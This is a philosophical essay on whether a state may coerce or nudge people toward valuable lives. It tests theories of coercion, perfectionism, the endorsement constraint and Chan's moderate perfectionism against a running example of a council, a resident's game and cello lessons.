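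Zimmerman's theory was meant to explain why coercion is wrong, and he gave two possible reasons. A utilitarian would object that the coercer frustrates the other person's strong desire to stay in their original situation. A Kantian would object that the coercer uses that person's preferences as a mere means to the coercer's own ends. The Kantian reason is hard to apply when the council is acting for Dana's sake. Zimmerman acknowledged this problem about paternalistic coercion of people who are irrational about their own ends, but did not pursue it.

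### Four policies for Dana

Suppose an evening on the game costs Dana £10, and the council adds a £1 tax. Playing now leaves her £1 worse off than it did last year, so the tax is a threat if the baseline is what normally happens. On a moral baseline, it is a threat only if she has a right to play untaxed. After twenty years the tax will be part of what normally happens, so on the first baseline it would no longer be a threat. That would be odd, because the council would still be doing the same thing. Nozick faced a similar problem with punishment. Nobody knows what the world would be like if crimes went unpunished, so he compared a threat of punishment with a world that lacked only that one act of punishing. One could likewise compare Dana's position with a world that lacked only her tax bill, and the tax would then be a threat however old it was.

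Free lessons are easier to classify. They are an offer on either baseline, because if Dana declines them, she has what she had before. Zimmerman would call them coercive only if the council had deliberately removed a better option, perhaps by refusing her old teacher a licence so that only its own classes remained. Jonathan Quong has used Nozick's account to object even to ordinary subsidies.

Making a benefit conditional on attending lessons could be either a threat or an offer. If the council introduces a £20 weekly payment for people who attend, and owes it to nobody, it is making an offer. If the £20 comes out of housing support that Dana already receives and has a right to, the council is threatening her on both baselines. The case is harder if she has a right to the money but has never received it. Lyons imagined a man who has owed a debt for so long that his creditor has given up hope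 of repayment, and who then proposes to repay it if the creditor does an unpleasant job for him. Compared with what normally happens, that is an offer. Zimmerman calls it coercive because the debtor is the one keeping the money from the creditor. A council that withheld support from people with a right to it, and then released it to those who took up the cello, would be doing much the same.

Finally, suppose that for years the council has paid half of Dana's subscription to a club where she plays the game. If it simply stops paying, she is poorer, but it does not coerce her in Nozick's sense, because it makes no conditional proposal. If it will keep paying only for members who also take a music lesson, her case resembles the addict's. By refusing, she would end up worse off than she had come to expect, but she might still have everything she has a right to. Nozick's rule makes this a threat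 because she prefers the old arrangement, while Wertheimer's test makes it one only if the years of payments have given her a right to more of them. Ordinary usage seems to fit Nozick's rule better, because most people would say that the council was threatening to cut her subsidy.

### Moked's way round the question

In *Perfectionism, Economic (Dis)incentives, and Political Coercion*, Moked (2009) thinks that a defender of such policies does not have to classify them as threats or offers. He is responding to Waldron's argument that taxing an activity "looks like coercion" because it adds an artificial cost, much as a robber adds the cost of death to keeping one's money. Moked breaks this argument into three steps: the tax adds an artificial cost, adding such a cost is making a threat, and making a threat is coercing. He disputes only the last step. He thinks a proposal coerces someone only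 if it puts enough pressure on her to remove the discouraged activity as a genuine option. A $1 tax on a $10 activity does not exert that much pressure, so it coerces nobody, whether or not it is a threat.

Zimmerman expresses a similar idea as a formula. Let *A* be the act that the coercer demands, *T* the consequence he threatens, and *u* how good an outcome is for the person he threatens. He coerces her only if

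*u*(*A* and not *T*) − *u*(*T* and not *A*) ≥ *n*,

where *n* is some threshold above zero. If a robber says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", the difference is presumably negative, and he has not coerced anyone who pays.

For Dana, *A* is an evening without the game and *T* is paying the extra £1. If she loves the game, going without it is worse for her than losing £1, so the difference is negative and she plays on. If she hardly cares whether she plays, the difference may be positive but will be tiny, and she can stay away without having been under much pressure. As Moked points out, mild incentives can change what many people do without putting much pressure on those who strongly resist.

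This argument about small taxes is convincing, and it is enough for Moked's aim of refuting people who reject *every* perfectionist policy on the ground that the state coerces. He accepts that it doesn't refute a weaker neutralism that applies only to coercive policies. The argument also has an awkward consequence for Raz. A £5 fine leaves the game about as open to Dana as a £5 tax does, so by Moked's test the fine does not coerce her into giving it up. The harm principle, which restricts only coercion, would then not forbid the fine.

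### Where the threshold lies

Moked does not say where the threshold lies, or whether it depends only on how hard an option is to refuse or partly on moral judgements. If it does depend partly on moral judgements, the circularity that troubled Wertheimer's account could return, since a critic and a defender of the tax might disagree about how much pressure is acceptable for the same reasons they disagree about the tax. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can be very precise. He imagines a robber who says "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", and admits that he has no clear intuition about whether this is coercion.

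Moked does not discuss income, but it must make some difference, since a price that one person ignores can put an activity out of another's reach. Income matters less when the charge on each evening is small. If the price rises from £10 to £11, a fixed budget buys one-eleventh fewer evenings, whether the player is Dana or someone rich. If both keep playing five evenings a week, each has to find another £5 a week. The rich player will not notice it, but Dana may have to spend less on food.

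Income matters much more if the council charges a lump sum. With a £500 annual licence, a well-paid neighbour could still play, but Dana could not if she could never raise £500. By Moked's test, the licence would coerce her but not the neighbour. To avoid coercing anyone, the council would have to set a fee its poorest players could afford, or vary it with income.

Small steps cause a different problem. If the council raises the tax by £1 every year, no single rise removes the game as an option, but after twenty years an evening costs £30. Anyone who thinks the council has by then put great pressure on Dana must be comparing that price with the original price or with the price without the tax, so they must still choose a baseline.

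Very large rewards also raise the question again. Suppose the council offered Dana £50,000 a year never to play again. She might find that as hard to resist as the threat of a ruinous fine. Anyone who thinks the fine would coerce her but the payment would not must rely on the difference between threats and offers. Moked's shortcut therefore works for mild policies but not for drastic ones.

### Is everything the state does coercive?

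Some critics would say it is a mistake to look at the pressure each policy exerts, because the state backs them all with force. Waldron wrote of the state that "ultimately it is what it is on account of its guns", even when it keeps them out of sight. According to Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Gerald Gaus held that exercising political power is unavoidably coercive. If that is right, the council needs the same sort of justification for opening a music school as for banning the game.

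Taken literally, the claim is false, because a government that names a public holiday or gives a composer a medal does not threaten anyone. Moked compares the claim to John Austin's theory that all legal rules are commands backed by threats, a theory legal philosophers abandoned long ago.

Moked accepts that a request from a boss, a teacher or an army officer can work like a threat, even if nobody meant it as one, when the subordinate has reason to fear reprisals. If the council is Dana's landlord and a housing officer recommends cello lessons, she may wonder what will happen to her tenancy if she says no. Moked regards such cases as foul play and asks what objection would remain if the state used only the penalties it had announced. This is slightly hasty, because Dana could reasonably fear a landlord who intends her no harm. But she is afraid because the landlord has power over her, and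 a leaflet in the library would not frighten her in the same way. Her fear is a good reason to stop housing officers from giving advice about music, but not to forbid all such recommendations by the council.

Critics have a better case against the taxes that pay for the music school. Mang accepts that these taxes are coercive and calls such policies "indirectly coercive", unlike compulsory education, which is directly coercive because people face penalties if they do not take part. Moked likewise says that a museum subsidy forces nobody to visit the museum. Both are right about Dana, who can ignore the school. But her neighbour, who hates music, can still object to having to help pay for it. Moked mentions the suggestion that the state could use lottery proceeds instead, and rightly calls it too easy. He prefers to deny that a policy needs everyone's consent. Another possible reply, which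 he finds in Chan, is that people may all want the state to support some valuable ways of life even though they disagree about which.

But the neighbour's taxes are just as coercive when they pay for street lamps, which neutralists rarely oppose. Neutralists really object to the council's reasons, and Gaus sets a strict standard under which every rational and reflective citizen must have a conclusive reason to accept a policy. He thinks anti-smoking policies fail this test, because people who value health can still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. A subsidised swimming pool would probably fail it too, since some residents value exercise but would rather keep the money.

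## The case for coercing people toward valuable lives

Dana's council could admit that banning the game is coercive and still defend the ban. Steven Wall, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism, reports that most perfectionists think a state may sometimes coerce people to promote the good. His example, which should trouble followers of Mill, is a ban on a dangerous recreational drug that would save many people from ruining their lives and stop only a few from living on their own terms. If living on one's own terms is just one part of a good life, it is unclear why it should always outweigh the other parts.

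Wall stipulates that the ban works and leaves few people worse off, which a real council could not assume. But his example shows that anyone who opposes every such ban must either give autonomy unusual weight or, like Feinberg, treat it as a right that nobody may trade off against other goods.

### George on vice and the moral environment

In *Making Men Moral*, Robert George (1993) defends coercion as a way to help people become morally better. He argues that it is not unjust in principle to punish vice, even when it has no victim. He accepts that no law can make anyone virtuous, because people become virtuous only by freely choosing what is right for the right reasons. But he thinks laws against tempting vices can help by stopping people from corrupting themselves further, removing bad examples that others might follow, and teaching people what is wrong. They can also protect what he calls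 the moral ecology, the surroundings in which people make the choices that form their characters.

*The Central Tradition* illustrates the last of these with parents who forbid their teenage sons to look at pornographic magazines. If other boys pass the magazines around freely, the parents will struggle to enforce the rule, and their sons will resent it more because their friends don't have to follow it. The parents have no authority over other people's children, so only public officials can change the boys' surroundings.

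The comparison with pollution is good on what families can do by themselves, but it is weaker in another respect, because smoke damages people's lungs whatever they decide, while a magazine usually affects a boy through his own decision to look at it. This difference matters more for adults such as Dana than for children, whom most liberals would protect anyway. The argument also applies mainly to what people do in front of others. It might justify closing a gambling arcade next to a school, but it gives the council little reason to stop Dana from playing alone at home.

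For that, George has to rely on the claim that the law may protect her from corrupting herself. Germain Grisez, whose moral theory George builds on, disagrees. Grisez thinks a government may sometimes restrict liberty to protect a community's moral ecology, but does not accept that moral paternalism can be justified.

George's argument is also hard to use against the game because, as Timothy Mulgan points out in a review of the book, George would suppress only what is morally wrong, not what is merely second best. If the game is just a poor way to spend an evening, the council cannot ban it on George's grounds. It would have to show that playing is a vice, perhaps because players gamble away money that their children need, but then the vice has victims and a follower of Mill might ban it too. Mulgan notes the same difficulty with prostitution and pornography, since many of their opponents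 object because they think somebody gets hurt.

George's criticism of Raz is more persuasive. Raz held that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good. If so, a law that removes only a worthless option destroys no valuable autonomy, and George (1991), in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, concludes that Raz has no ground for rejecting such laws in principle. Raz replies that criminal penalties restrict too much and insult the people subject to them. This reply works much better against prison than against a block on a single game, so George seems to be right about narrow and mild measures. But his argument only removes an objection to them, and he himself thinks there are often good reasons to tolerate what is wrong.

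### Conly and people's own aims

Sarah Conly wants governments to coerce people more than they now do, but she rejects perfectionism. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues for banning cigarettes and trans fats, making restaurants serve smaller portions, and limiting how much debt people can take on. Her reason is that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends. If a man is about to swallow antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, a bystander should grab his arm, even if he protests. Conly thinks smoking is essentially similar. Most smokers probably wish they did not smoke, yet after decades of warnings and high prices, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She thinks whether a ban is justified depends only on its benefits and drawbacks, and the drawbacks include people's dislike of being bossed around.

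Conly differs most clearly from George and Hurka over a man who lies stoned in his basement watching bad sitcoms and wants nothing more. A perfectionist will say his life is going badly and may see a reason to interfere. Conly would leave him alone unless he has aims that this way of living frustrates. By the same reasoning, she could support a ban on Dana's game if Dana wants to play music again and keeps failing to start. If Dana has lost interest in the cello, the value of music gives Conly no reason to interfere.

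Critics have replied that this is still perfectionism, only indirect. People usually have several aims and have to decide how much each one matters. A smoker may want both to live long and to keep smoking, and may think the pleasure worth losing some years of life. A government that bans cigarettes for his sake imposes its own view of how much his health should count, even though it doesn't impose a new aim on him.

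Conly's partial answer is that people often abandon their own rankings under temptation. They write a sensible shopping list at home, then buy cupcakes when they smell them in the bakery. A government that holds someone to the list is at least using his own ranking. This answer works well for smokers who regret smoking, but not for a smoker who has thought calmly about the risk and still prefers to smoke. A paternalist who treats that preference as proof of faulty reasoning leaves no way for anyone to count as knowingly accepting the risk. Conly's theory can avoid this mistake, since she could count such smokers as people who lose from the ban. But a general ban would still stop them from smoking, so it may matter little to them that its justification isn't perfectionist.

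Peter de Marneffe, who defends some paternalistic restrictions on prostitution in *Liberalism and Prostitution* (2009), would set firmer limits. According to Conly, he suggests that governments should never interfere paternalistically with political liberty or with freedom of thought, expression, worship or movement. They may restrict other liberties only to protect goods that are essential to people's well-being or continued autonomy. Playing the game is not one of his basic liberties, so a ban could pass this test if the game were making players lose their homes, but probably not if its worst effect were that they neglected the cello. Conly refuses to rule out any area in advance, because people can make serious mistakes in all of them. De Marneffe's rule would sometimes stop a government from doing good, but citizens can tell much more easily when a government has broken it.

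### The endorsement constraint

Will Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin defend the endorsement constraint, the claim that an activity improves a person's life only if she endorses its value. Perfectionists should take this claim seriously, because it implies that coercion fails by their own standards. Kymlicka concludes that a state defeats its own purpose when it overrides people's values for their own good.

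The constraint is most convincing about worship. It is hard to believe that a man benefits from reciting prayers he thinks are addressed to nobody. Wall reports the complaint that the constraint's defenders generalise too quickly from such cases. Someone who exercises only under protest still gets a stronger heart, and a boy who hated every reading lesson can still read. Friendship is more like worship, since two people who see no value in each other's company are not friends. Music seems to fall in between. Dana could learn the technique against her will, but she would miss much of what makes playing worthwhile.

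Hurka replies by asking how strong the constraint is meant to be, an argument Sládeček (2021) sets out in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*. On the strong version, an activity has no value for a person unless she endorses it, while on the weak version her endorsement adds value to an activity that may have some anyway. Suppose, leaving aside any harm from the coercion itself, that an evening of cello is worth 10 to Dana if she endorses it and 4 if she does not, and that an evening of the game, which she does endorse, is worth 1. On the weak version, compulsory lessons would raise the value of her evening from 1 to 4 even if she never endorsed them. Only the strong version, on which unendorsed cello is worth 0, would rule the lessons out as self-defeating.

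The strong version is hard to believe. Sládeček mentions Kafka, who was dissatisfied with work that nearly everyone else thinks extraordinary. His low opinion of it did not make it worthless. The example does not settle the question, because a book can be great without its writing having been good for the writer. But it would be strange to say that Kafka's achievement added nothing to his life merely because he judged it too harshly.

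Hurka (2018), in *A Surprisingly Common Dilemma*, also finds a general difficulty in views on which a thing is good only if someone believes it is good, and the strong constraint appears to be one of them. If Dana believes that playing the cello is valuable whatever she thinks of it, her belief is false according to the strong constraint. If she believes that playing is valuable only because she believes it is, she seems to have had no reason to start believing it.

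It is also unclear what counts as endorsement. Wall imagines citizens who have no opinion about the value of art but visit museums because the government gives them a tax break for doing so. They do not affirm the value of art, but they are not alienated from it either, and perhaps that is enough for the visits to do them some good. Sládeček reports that Richard Arneson points to people who think an activity is valuable but have not made it one of their own aims. Dworkin's constraint concerns things that a person thinks have *no* value, so it does not show that pushing such people into the activity would fail to benefit them. Sládeček objects that a man who admires achievement more than lying on the couch with a beer has not thereby agreed to let anyone take away the couch. That is true, but it challenges the council's right to interfere, whereas the endorsement constraint was supposed to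 show that interference brings no benefit.

### Can endorsement come later?

Defenders of coercion can also accept the constraint and say that endorsement often follows habit. On George's reading, Aristotle knew that people who behave well only from fear of punishment are not virtuous. But he thought that most people follow their passions and will not listen to arguments, so the law has to calm them first. He thought that once they are used to acting well, some begin to see the point of it. Aquinas similarly hoped that people would come to do willingly what they had first done from fear.

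In Hurka's example, a philosopher knows that he would do better to read philosophy but badly wants to watch television, and his wife makes him read. He may soon be reading because he wants to, and be grateful to her. Sládeček accepts that a wife or room-mate might turn the television off, but thinks it would be quite different if the police came to the flat to do it. Aristotle held nearly the opposite view, that people hate an individual who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but do not find the law burdensome when it commands what is good.

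Each of them seems to be right about a different kind of case. People may well resent a general rule less than a rule that applies only to them, which is also George's point about the teenage boys. But a general rule feels much more personal when an officer is in their home to enforce it. Sládeček also has a point about trust. A husband knows his wife, can argue with her, and has probably given her some licence to nag him, none of which is true of the police.

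Schools provide the most familiar support for the argument from habit. Pupils have to study Shakespeare, and some come to love the plays. Sládeček accepts this kind of mild coercion, and adds that it can be worthwhile even for those who never read Shakespeare again, because they may still understand why other people value him. But most adults, unlike children, have already had the chance to find out what they like. Conly, who doubts that governments can impose values at all, expects that compulsory poetry readings would make some people who are indifferent to poetry hate it.

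### Compulsory lessons and a banned game

Suppose the council orders Dana to attend a cello lesson every Tuesday. She is an unusually good candidate, because she once loved the cello and may still think it worth playing. The constraint may not rule out a benefit to her, and the habit could well return. But the council would have to make a law for residents in general, most of whom have never touched a cello. George notes Aristotle's remark that private education has an advantage over public education, since rest and fasting are good for fevers in general but perhaps not for a particular patient. An old friend might guess correctly that Dana needs a push, but a law that pushed everyone would make many people play badly and, if Conly is right, give people who had merely been indifferent to music a lasting dislike of it.

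A ban on the game avoids most of this. Hurka imagines ten activities ranked from best to worst. If a government forbids only the worst, people can still choose freely among the other nine and spend their time on something they endorse. He adds that if the forbidden activity has no value, endorsing it cannot give it any, so people lose nothing of value when it is banned. The endorsement constraint is therefore a weaker objection to the ban than to the lessons. Wall illustrates the same difference with laws against prostitution, which do not force anyone to take up an activity she considers worthless.

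The asymmetry is real, but three things limit what the council can use it to justify. One is that Dana enjoys the game. Sládeček points out that people who lose a trivial pleasure feel the loss and resent it. If pleasure is an objective good, as Rice thinks, then the game also has at least a little value. Reichlin, who doubts that pleasure is an objective good, could give the loss less weight.

The benefit of the ban also depends on what Dana does instead. If she switches to a similar game, her evenings are no better and the council has annoyed her for nothing. The ban would do most good if she had a music school to go to, but then the school alone might have been enough.

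Finally, the council could repeat the argument. After banning the tenth activity on Hurka's list, it could ban the ninth on the ground that eight remain, and continue until only the cello was left. Together the bans would compel Dana to play, even though no single ban would. Hurka can prevent this by limiting bans to activities that are bad in themselves, not merely the worst available. He then needs a way to identify them. His example is homosexuality, which some people think intrinsically evil, and it shows how dangerous the category is. Sládeček replies that particular groups hold this opinion, often for religious reasons, and that it does not justify a state ban.

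Dworkin tried to extend the constraint to bans. He thought that living well means responding skilfully to the challenge of one's circumstances, and that others cannot improve this challenge when they have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. On this view, Dana does better to face the game and turn it down than to live where nobody can play it. Resisting temptation can be admirable, but by the same argument laws against fraud would not improve people's lives, since they also simplify them, and nobody thinks that pensioners would live better if more people tried to defraud them. Dworkin later relied on a right to ethical independence, which does not require showing that bans fail to benefit people.

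### Error, abuse and the cost of enforcement

Defenders of coercion admit that governments will make some mistakes. George says that a law against vice is unjust unless the conduct really is immoral, and that no majority may turn its prejudices into law. He also mentions Michael Moore, another natural law theorist, who shares important parts of his approach but rejects some of his views on sexual morality. So two people can accept George's theory and still disagree about which laws are unjust. This is a serious problem because mistakes in applying the theory can lead to criminal convictions.

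Conly considers an argument by Edward Glaeser that legislators will make worse choices for people than people make for themselves. Dana has more reason than any councillor to care how her evenings go, and a company that sells games can lobby a few councillors more easily than it can persuade the whole public. Conly grants some of this, but replies that Dana feels the temptation, while someone considering another person's purchase can look at the figures calmly. This is a good reply when temptation causes the mistake, but calmness gives councillors, who may never have met Dana, no advantage in judging how much music matters to her.

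Conly replies that lobbying and abuse affect every kind of legislation, and that people do not give up on law because of them. Wall mentions similar replies by other perfectionists, including the suggestion that legal rights can prevent the worst abuses. But a burglary law that works badly probably still leaves people safer than they would be without it, whereas a paternalistic law that works badly can easily leave the people it was meant to help worse off.

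George and Conly both discuss drug laws. George finds good practical arguments on each side, and says his theory is as compatible with tolerance, education and rehabilitation as with prohibition. He accepts that enforcing a ban may lead to violations of privacy and other basic rights. Conly is blunter about the marijuana ban, which she thinks brought very small benefits and extremely great expense and harm. When she wrote, the United States was spending billions of dollars a year on its war on drugs, yet pupils could get marijuana in almost any American high school, and the illegal trade contributed to murderous fights between cartels in northern Mexico. She concedes that such bad laws are hard to repeal once people are used to them. A council that banned Dana's game could at least set the ban to expire unless the councillors could show that people were spending their evenings better.

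## Enabling valuable options and Chan's moderate perfectionism

A council that gave up on banning the game could still open a music school. Joseph Chan's theory suits such a council because he believes in objective goods but is quite cautious about how states should promote them. In *Legitimacy, unanimity, and perfectionism*, Chan (2000) defends moderate perfectionism against the charge that a state acts illegitimately when it promotes the good life.

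### Four limits on perfectionism

Chan's perfectionism is moderate in four ways:

1. The state promotes the good mainly without coercion.
2. It relies on piecemeal judgements about particular goods, and needs no complete doctrine of how to live.
3. It treats the good life as one consideration among several, so justice or public order may outweigh it.
4. It is one of many centres of promotion, and voluntary associations do much of the work.

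A government can respect one of these limits while ignoring another. If it banned heroin because addiction ruins lives, it would coerce people based on one modest judgement. If it opened a free school of Confucian ethics, it would force nobody to attend but would rely on a complete doctrine.

The piecemeal judgements concern two sorts of goods. As Mang explains, Chan's "agency goods" are virtues or dispositions that are part of a good life, such as practical wisdom and courage. His "prudential goods" contribute to a good life, and include aesthetic experience and human relationships. Moderate perfectionists also judge some ways of life to be impoverished because they contain very little of either. Mang's examples are hard-drug addiction and long hours of mind-numbing labour, the second of which comes from the philosopher Simon Caney. These judgements support a music school quite well. They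 give the council much less reason to act against Dana's game, since a few wasted hours each evening are not a way of life, and she may have friends and a good job.

People can agree on such judgements partly because they don't rank the goods. But the council may have only enough money for a music school or a swimming pool. Chan's third limit helps here, because the council can choose by cost, or by which residents have the fewest options now, without saying that music is better than swimming. It helps less if twice as many residents would like a bingo hall, because the council must then either build it or claim that music is worth more than bingo, which is the kind of claim that moderate perfectionists hoped to avoid.

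There will also be people who do not benefit from a particular good. Mang mentions hermits, for whom human relationships may have no value, and suggests saying only that such relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". Quong objects that a state usually cannot treat the exceptions differently from everyone else. This is a serious problem for a ban, which also restricts the exceptions, but a resident who gets nothing from music does not have to use the music school. He still pays for it, and Mang answers that the state should support many valuable ways of life and that people should judge its policies as a whole. The same resident might use the climbing wall, for example.

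Chan's fourth limit would let the council give grants to a choir, a folk club and a brass band instead of running everything itself. If one of them teaches badly, residents can go to another. But the council still has to decide who gets a grant, and it couldn't turn down an application from the game's makers without some idea of what is worthwhile. Associations can also put at least as much pressure on people as a council does, since someone who leaves a church choir can lose most of her friends.

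### The demand for unanimity

Many liberals think that even a state this gentle acts wrongly if it relies on views that some citizens reasonably reject. John Rawls explained reasonable disagreement by what he called the burdens of judgment: evidence conflicts, important concepts are vague, and people with different experience of life weigh the same considerations differently. Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* sets out the usual argument from such disagreement. People can reasonably disagree about the good life, and a state owes each of them respect when it justifies its use of power, so its justification may not appeal to any view of the good life. Rawls applied this restriction only to constitutional matters and basic justice, which would probably leave the council free to open its school. Others, such as Gaus, apply it to everything a state does.

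Chan replies that a demand for unanimity would also rule out much policy on justice. Dana's neighbours may disagree about whether to build cheap housing on the playing fields, or how much more the rich should pay in local tax, and all the burdens that Rawls described affect these disputes too. If the council must not open a music school until every reasonable resident accepts the grounds for it, it must not adopt a housing policy either. Most neutralists would find that intolerable. They could ask for agreement only on general principles or a fair decision procedure, but then perfectionists can do the same. Residents who disagree about cellos might still agree that an elected council should spend something on worthwhile pursuits.

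Quong rejects the parallel. As Mang reports his view, citizens must accept certain ideas of justice to count as reasonable, so their disagreements about justice start from common ground, whereas their disagreements about the good life can be foundational. This fairly describes how a dispute over tax rates differs from one between a monk and a hedonist, but it does not fit the music school very well. Two residents who both value skill, pleasure and company may disagree only about how much an orchestra would add, and that disagreement is no deeper than most arguments about housing. Part of Quong's common ground is also true by definition, since anyone who rejected it would not count as reasonable.

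Chan's opponents can still consistently accept the demand for unanimity if they also conclude that states may do very little about justice. Few of the liberals who object to music schools would accept that conclusion.

### *Confucian Perfectionism* and its critics

In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), Chan asks what a modern state may take from Confucianism, an ancient and comprehensive doctrine. Confucians have generally held that rulers must look after people's material welfare and help them to become virtuous. *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism* lists public-spiritedness, benevolence, righteousness and a readiness to defer to authority among the main Confucian virtues. Chan argues that an updated version of this conception of the good is relevant to pluralistic democracies as well as to societies whose members already hold it, so long as nobody presents it as a package. An official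 who wants the state to promote filial piety, the devotion children owe their parents, may not appeal to its central place in Confucianism and must give reasons that do not require people to accept Confucianism first.

One of Chan's reasons for this restriction is civility, by which he means citizens' concern for what they have in common even when they disagree. He thinks a state that promoted a whole doctrine would easily damage civility.

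According to Mang, Wall found this puzzling because a complete doctrine can include civility, and a Confucian government might have good Confucian reasons to compromise and to avoid imposing the whole truth as it sees it. Mang replies that not all citizens would accept even a civil doctrine, so they could not use it to justify laws to one another. He also denies that moderate perfectionists need a complete philosophical defence of civility, because there are enough reasons for it that do not depend on any particular doctrine.

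Mang seems right about what officials should say at a public meeting, and Wall seems right that they may believe much more than they say. Wall's civil Confucian and Chan's moderate perfectionist would probably open the same music school for the same stated reasons. They are more likely to disagree when civility would require giving up a valuable policy, for instance because it would badly offend a tenth of the town. The Confucian can draw on the rest of her doctrine to judge how much offence is worth causing, while the moderate has only a list of goods and a general belief that civility matters.

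Tahzib agrees that perfectionists can do without a complete doctrine, but he complains that it is unclear what moderate perfectionists mean by saying that no reasonable person could reject their judgements. People can sensibly dispute any of these judgements, and checking what all reasonable people actually think would be daunting. Tahzib would therefore build the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence into the definition of a reasonable citizen, much as Rawls did with freedom, equality and fairness. A resident who thought art had no value in itself would then count as unreasonable, and the council could dismiss his objection to its gallery.

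Mang calls this preaching to the converted, since it assumes what perfectionists need to show. But his own position has weakened. In 2013 he argued that all rational people should accept the judgements he relied on. He now says perfectionists need not claim that nobody can reasonably reject these judgements, only that they are sound, widely accepted, not highly controversial and independent of any complete doctrine. This is more believable, but it means that a resident with a thoughtful objection to the school will be told, in effect, that few people share it and that the council thinks he is wrong. People who lose a vote on housing are treated in much the same way. Moderate perfectionists who take this line no longer try to meet the demand for unanimity and must rely on Chan's argument that the demand was unreasonable.

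Mang's disagreement with Chan shows how little a moderate state may promote. Mang accepts that deep personal relationships are a widely shared good, but thinks filial piety, as Confucians understand it, is too closely tied to their doctrine to qualify. Chan answers that people from any background can debate such values and revise them until others see their point. Mang thinks it is too early to assume this will work. He also rejects the idea that a state could be fair by promoting Confucian, Christian, Islamic and other values in turn, because doing so would probably offend everybody. By his standard, Dana's council may support singing but should be wary of supporting hymns for being hymns.

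### What "non-coercive" covers

A council that gives up coercion can still create an option by opening the school, tell people about it, lower its price, honour those who take it up, or discourage rival options. None of these need involve a threat, but some leave a resident who declines the option worse off than before.

Opening the school usually leaves Dana's existing options in place. If she ignores it, she can still spend her evenings on the same game, and she is poorer only by her share of the taxes. This assumes that the council built on empty land. If it took over the hall where her friends used to meet and play, she has lost that option whether or not she enrols.

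Telling Dana about the school enables her in much the same way as opening it does. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, argues that people have more freedom of choice when they can find out what their options are and how to get them. Amazon sells around 75 million products in the United States, and its customers would have much less choice if they had to click through them one by one in no particular order. Similarly, the school does Dana little good if she has never heard of it, so a leaflet helps to make it a real option for her. Weekly text messages are harder to defend on this ground, because she learns all she needs from the first and has to keep deleting the rest.

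Lower prices also tend to leave her no worse off. Schmidt says subsidies do not restrict people's freedom of choice. But subsidies can cause indirect losses. If a subsidy for the cello draws half the students out of a pottery class, the class may close, which would leave the remaining potters worse off even though they refused nothing.

Honours are trickier. Esteem is partly comparative, so going without an honour becomes a greater disadvantage as more people receive it. Nobody in the town is worse off because one local composer has a medal. But if the council printed the names of all its music students in the newsletter, and most residents enrolled, neighbours would start to notice whose names were missing.

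Discouraging the game is different again, because it makes things worse for people who keep playing. If the council keeps the game's advertisements off its buses, Dana may find fewer people to play against. If it puts unflattering warnings on the loading screen, she may enjoy her evenings less. These costs are small and may be worth imposing. The council has not threatened Dana, but it has not merely offered her something either. A theory that sorts policies only into coercive and non-coercive puts the warnings in the same category as the school, although a resident who wants to be left alone has a complaint about the warnings that does not apply to the school.

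### Can a new option make someone worse off?

In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the endorsement constraint) challenged the assumption, made so far, that a new option cannot harm someone who turns it down. Stanners (2017) finds seven separate harms in Gerald Dworkin's discussion. Some hardly affect a music school. For example, a bank teller who knows the combination to the safe is more likely to be threatened than one who doesn't, and it may be unfair for a rich man to be able to buy his way out of conscription. Others are more relevant to Dana.

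The simplest is the effort of deciding. Some psychologists think that people with very many options choose badly, regret their choices or give up, but Schmidt finds the evidence weak. A review of 50 studies by Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect of virtually zero, because more choice made things worse in some studies and better in others. A later review suggested that the effect depends on things like how hard the task is and whether people already know what they like. Adding one school to people's options is unlikely to overwhelm them.

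A new option can also change an old one. Dworkin takes the example of giving blood from the social researcher Richard Titmuss. Once people can sell their blood, donors are giving away something that has a price, and may feel that the gift is no longer needed. Stanners objects that donors can still give selflessly. That is true, but they may find it less worthwhile. Similarly, if the council began paying musicians to play in a care home where volunteers had played for years, the volunteers could carry on, but they might find it less worthwhile to do unpaid what others did for wages.

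The school may also lead other people to hold Dana responsible for not playing. While the town has nowhere to play, nobody can blame her, but once the school opens, not playing looks like her own decision. Dworkin adds that people feel pressure to conform when many others take up an option, even if nobody means to pressure them. Dana cannot escape all the effects of the school by staying away, because she still has to live among people who use it. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, notes that Dworkin made this point against Rawls, who had assumed that people who do not want a liberty can simply not use it.

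David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* develops the idea about responsibility into an argument against giving patients a right to euthanasia. He argues that the option could harm patients even if they never made mistakes and so chose euthanasia only when they would benefit from it. An offer lets a person accept or decline, but it takes away the possibility of things staying as they were without her having to choose. Someone invited to dinner, for example, can no longer be absent simply because nobody asked her. She may sensibly accept because refusing would be awkward, and still wish she hadn't been invited.

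Normally a patient doesn't have to justify being alive. If doctors offer him death and he declines, other people can regard his survival as his choice and ask him to justify it. Most of what still makes his life worth living may depend on their company and respect, and some of them may be paying for his care. If he thinks they will find his reasons inadequate, he may be better off accepting death, even though he would have been best off without the option. Velleman compares this to duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man may have good reason to fight because refusing would disgrace him, and a law that prevented duels would remove that reason. Velleman denies that his view is paternalistic in the objectionable sense, because he claims that the offer itself would harm patients, not that they would choose badly. Rippon, in *Imposing Options on People in Poverty*, argues similarly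 that people in poverty could be better off selling an organ if they are allowed to, but better off still if they are not allowed to.

The music school is very different from euthanasia. If Dana's sister asks why she never goes, Dana can say that she is tired, and her sister will probably drop the subject. But the comparison helps to identify what makes declining an offer burdensome. The burden is greater when the offer is addressed to one person, when others know she has received it, when they would gain from her accepting, and when they regard refusal as unreasonable. A letter from the council to Dana's flat, copied to her doctor and offering free lessons "for people who spend too long gaming", has most of these features, while a sign outside the school has almost none.

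Dana would also learn from such a letter what the council thinks of her. Velleman's example is a pupil who is offered extra lessons and takes the offer to mean that she is falling behind, even if she is doing well. The council could not avoid this by first asking Dana whether she would like to receive such offers, since she would learn the same thing from the question. It could instead advertise the school to everyone.

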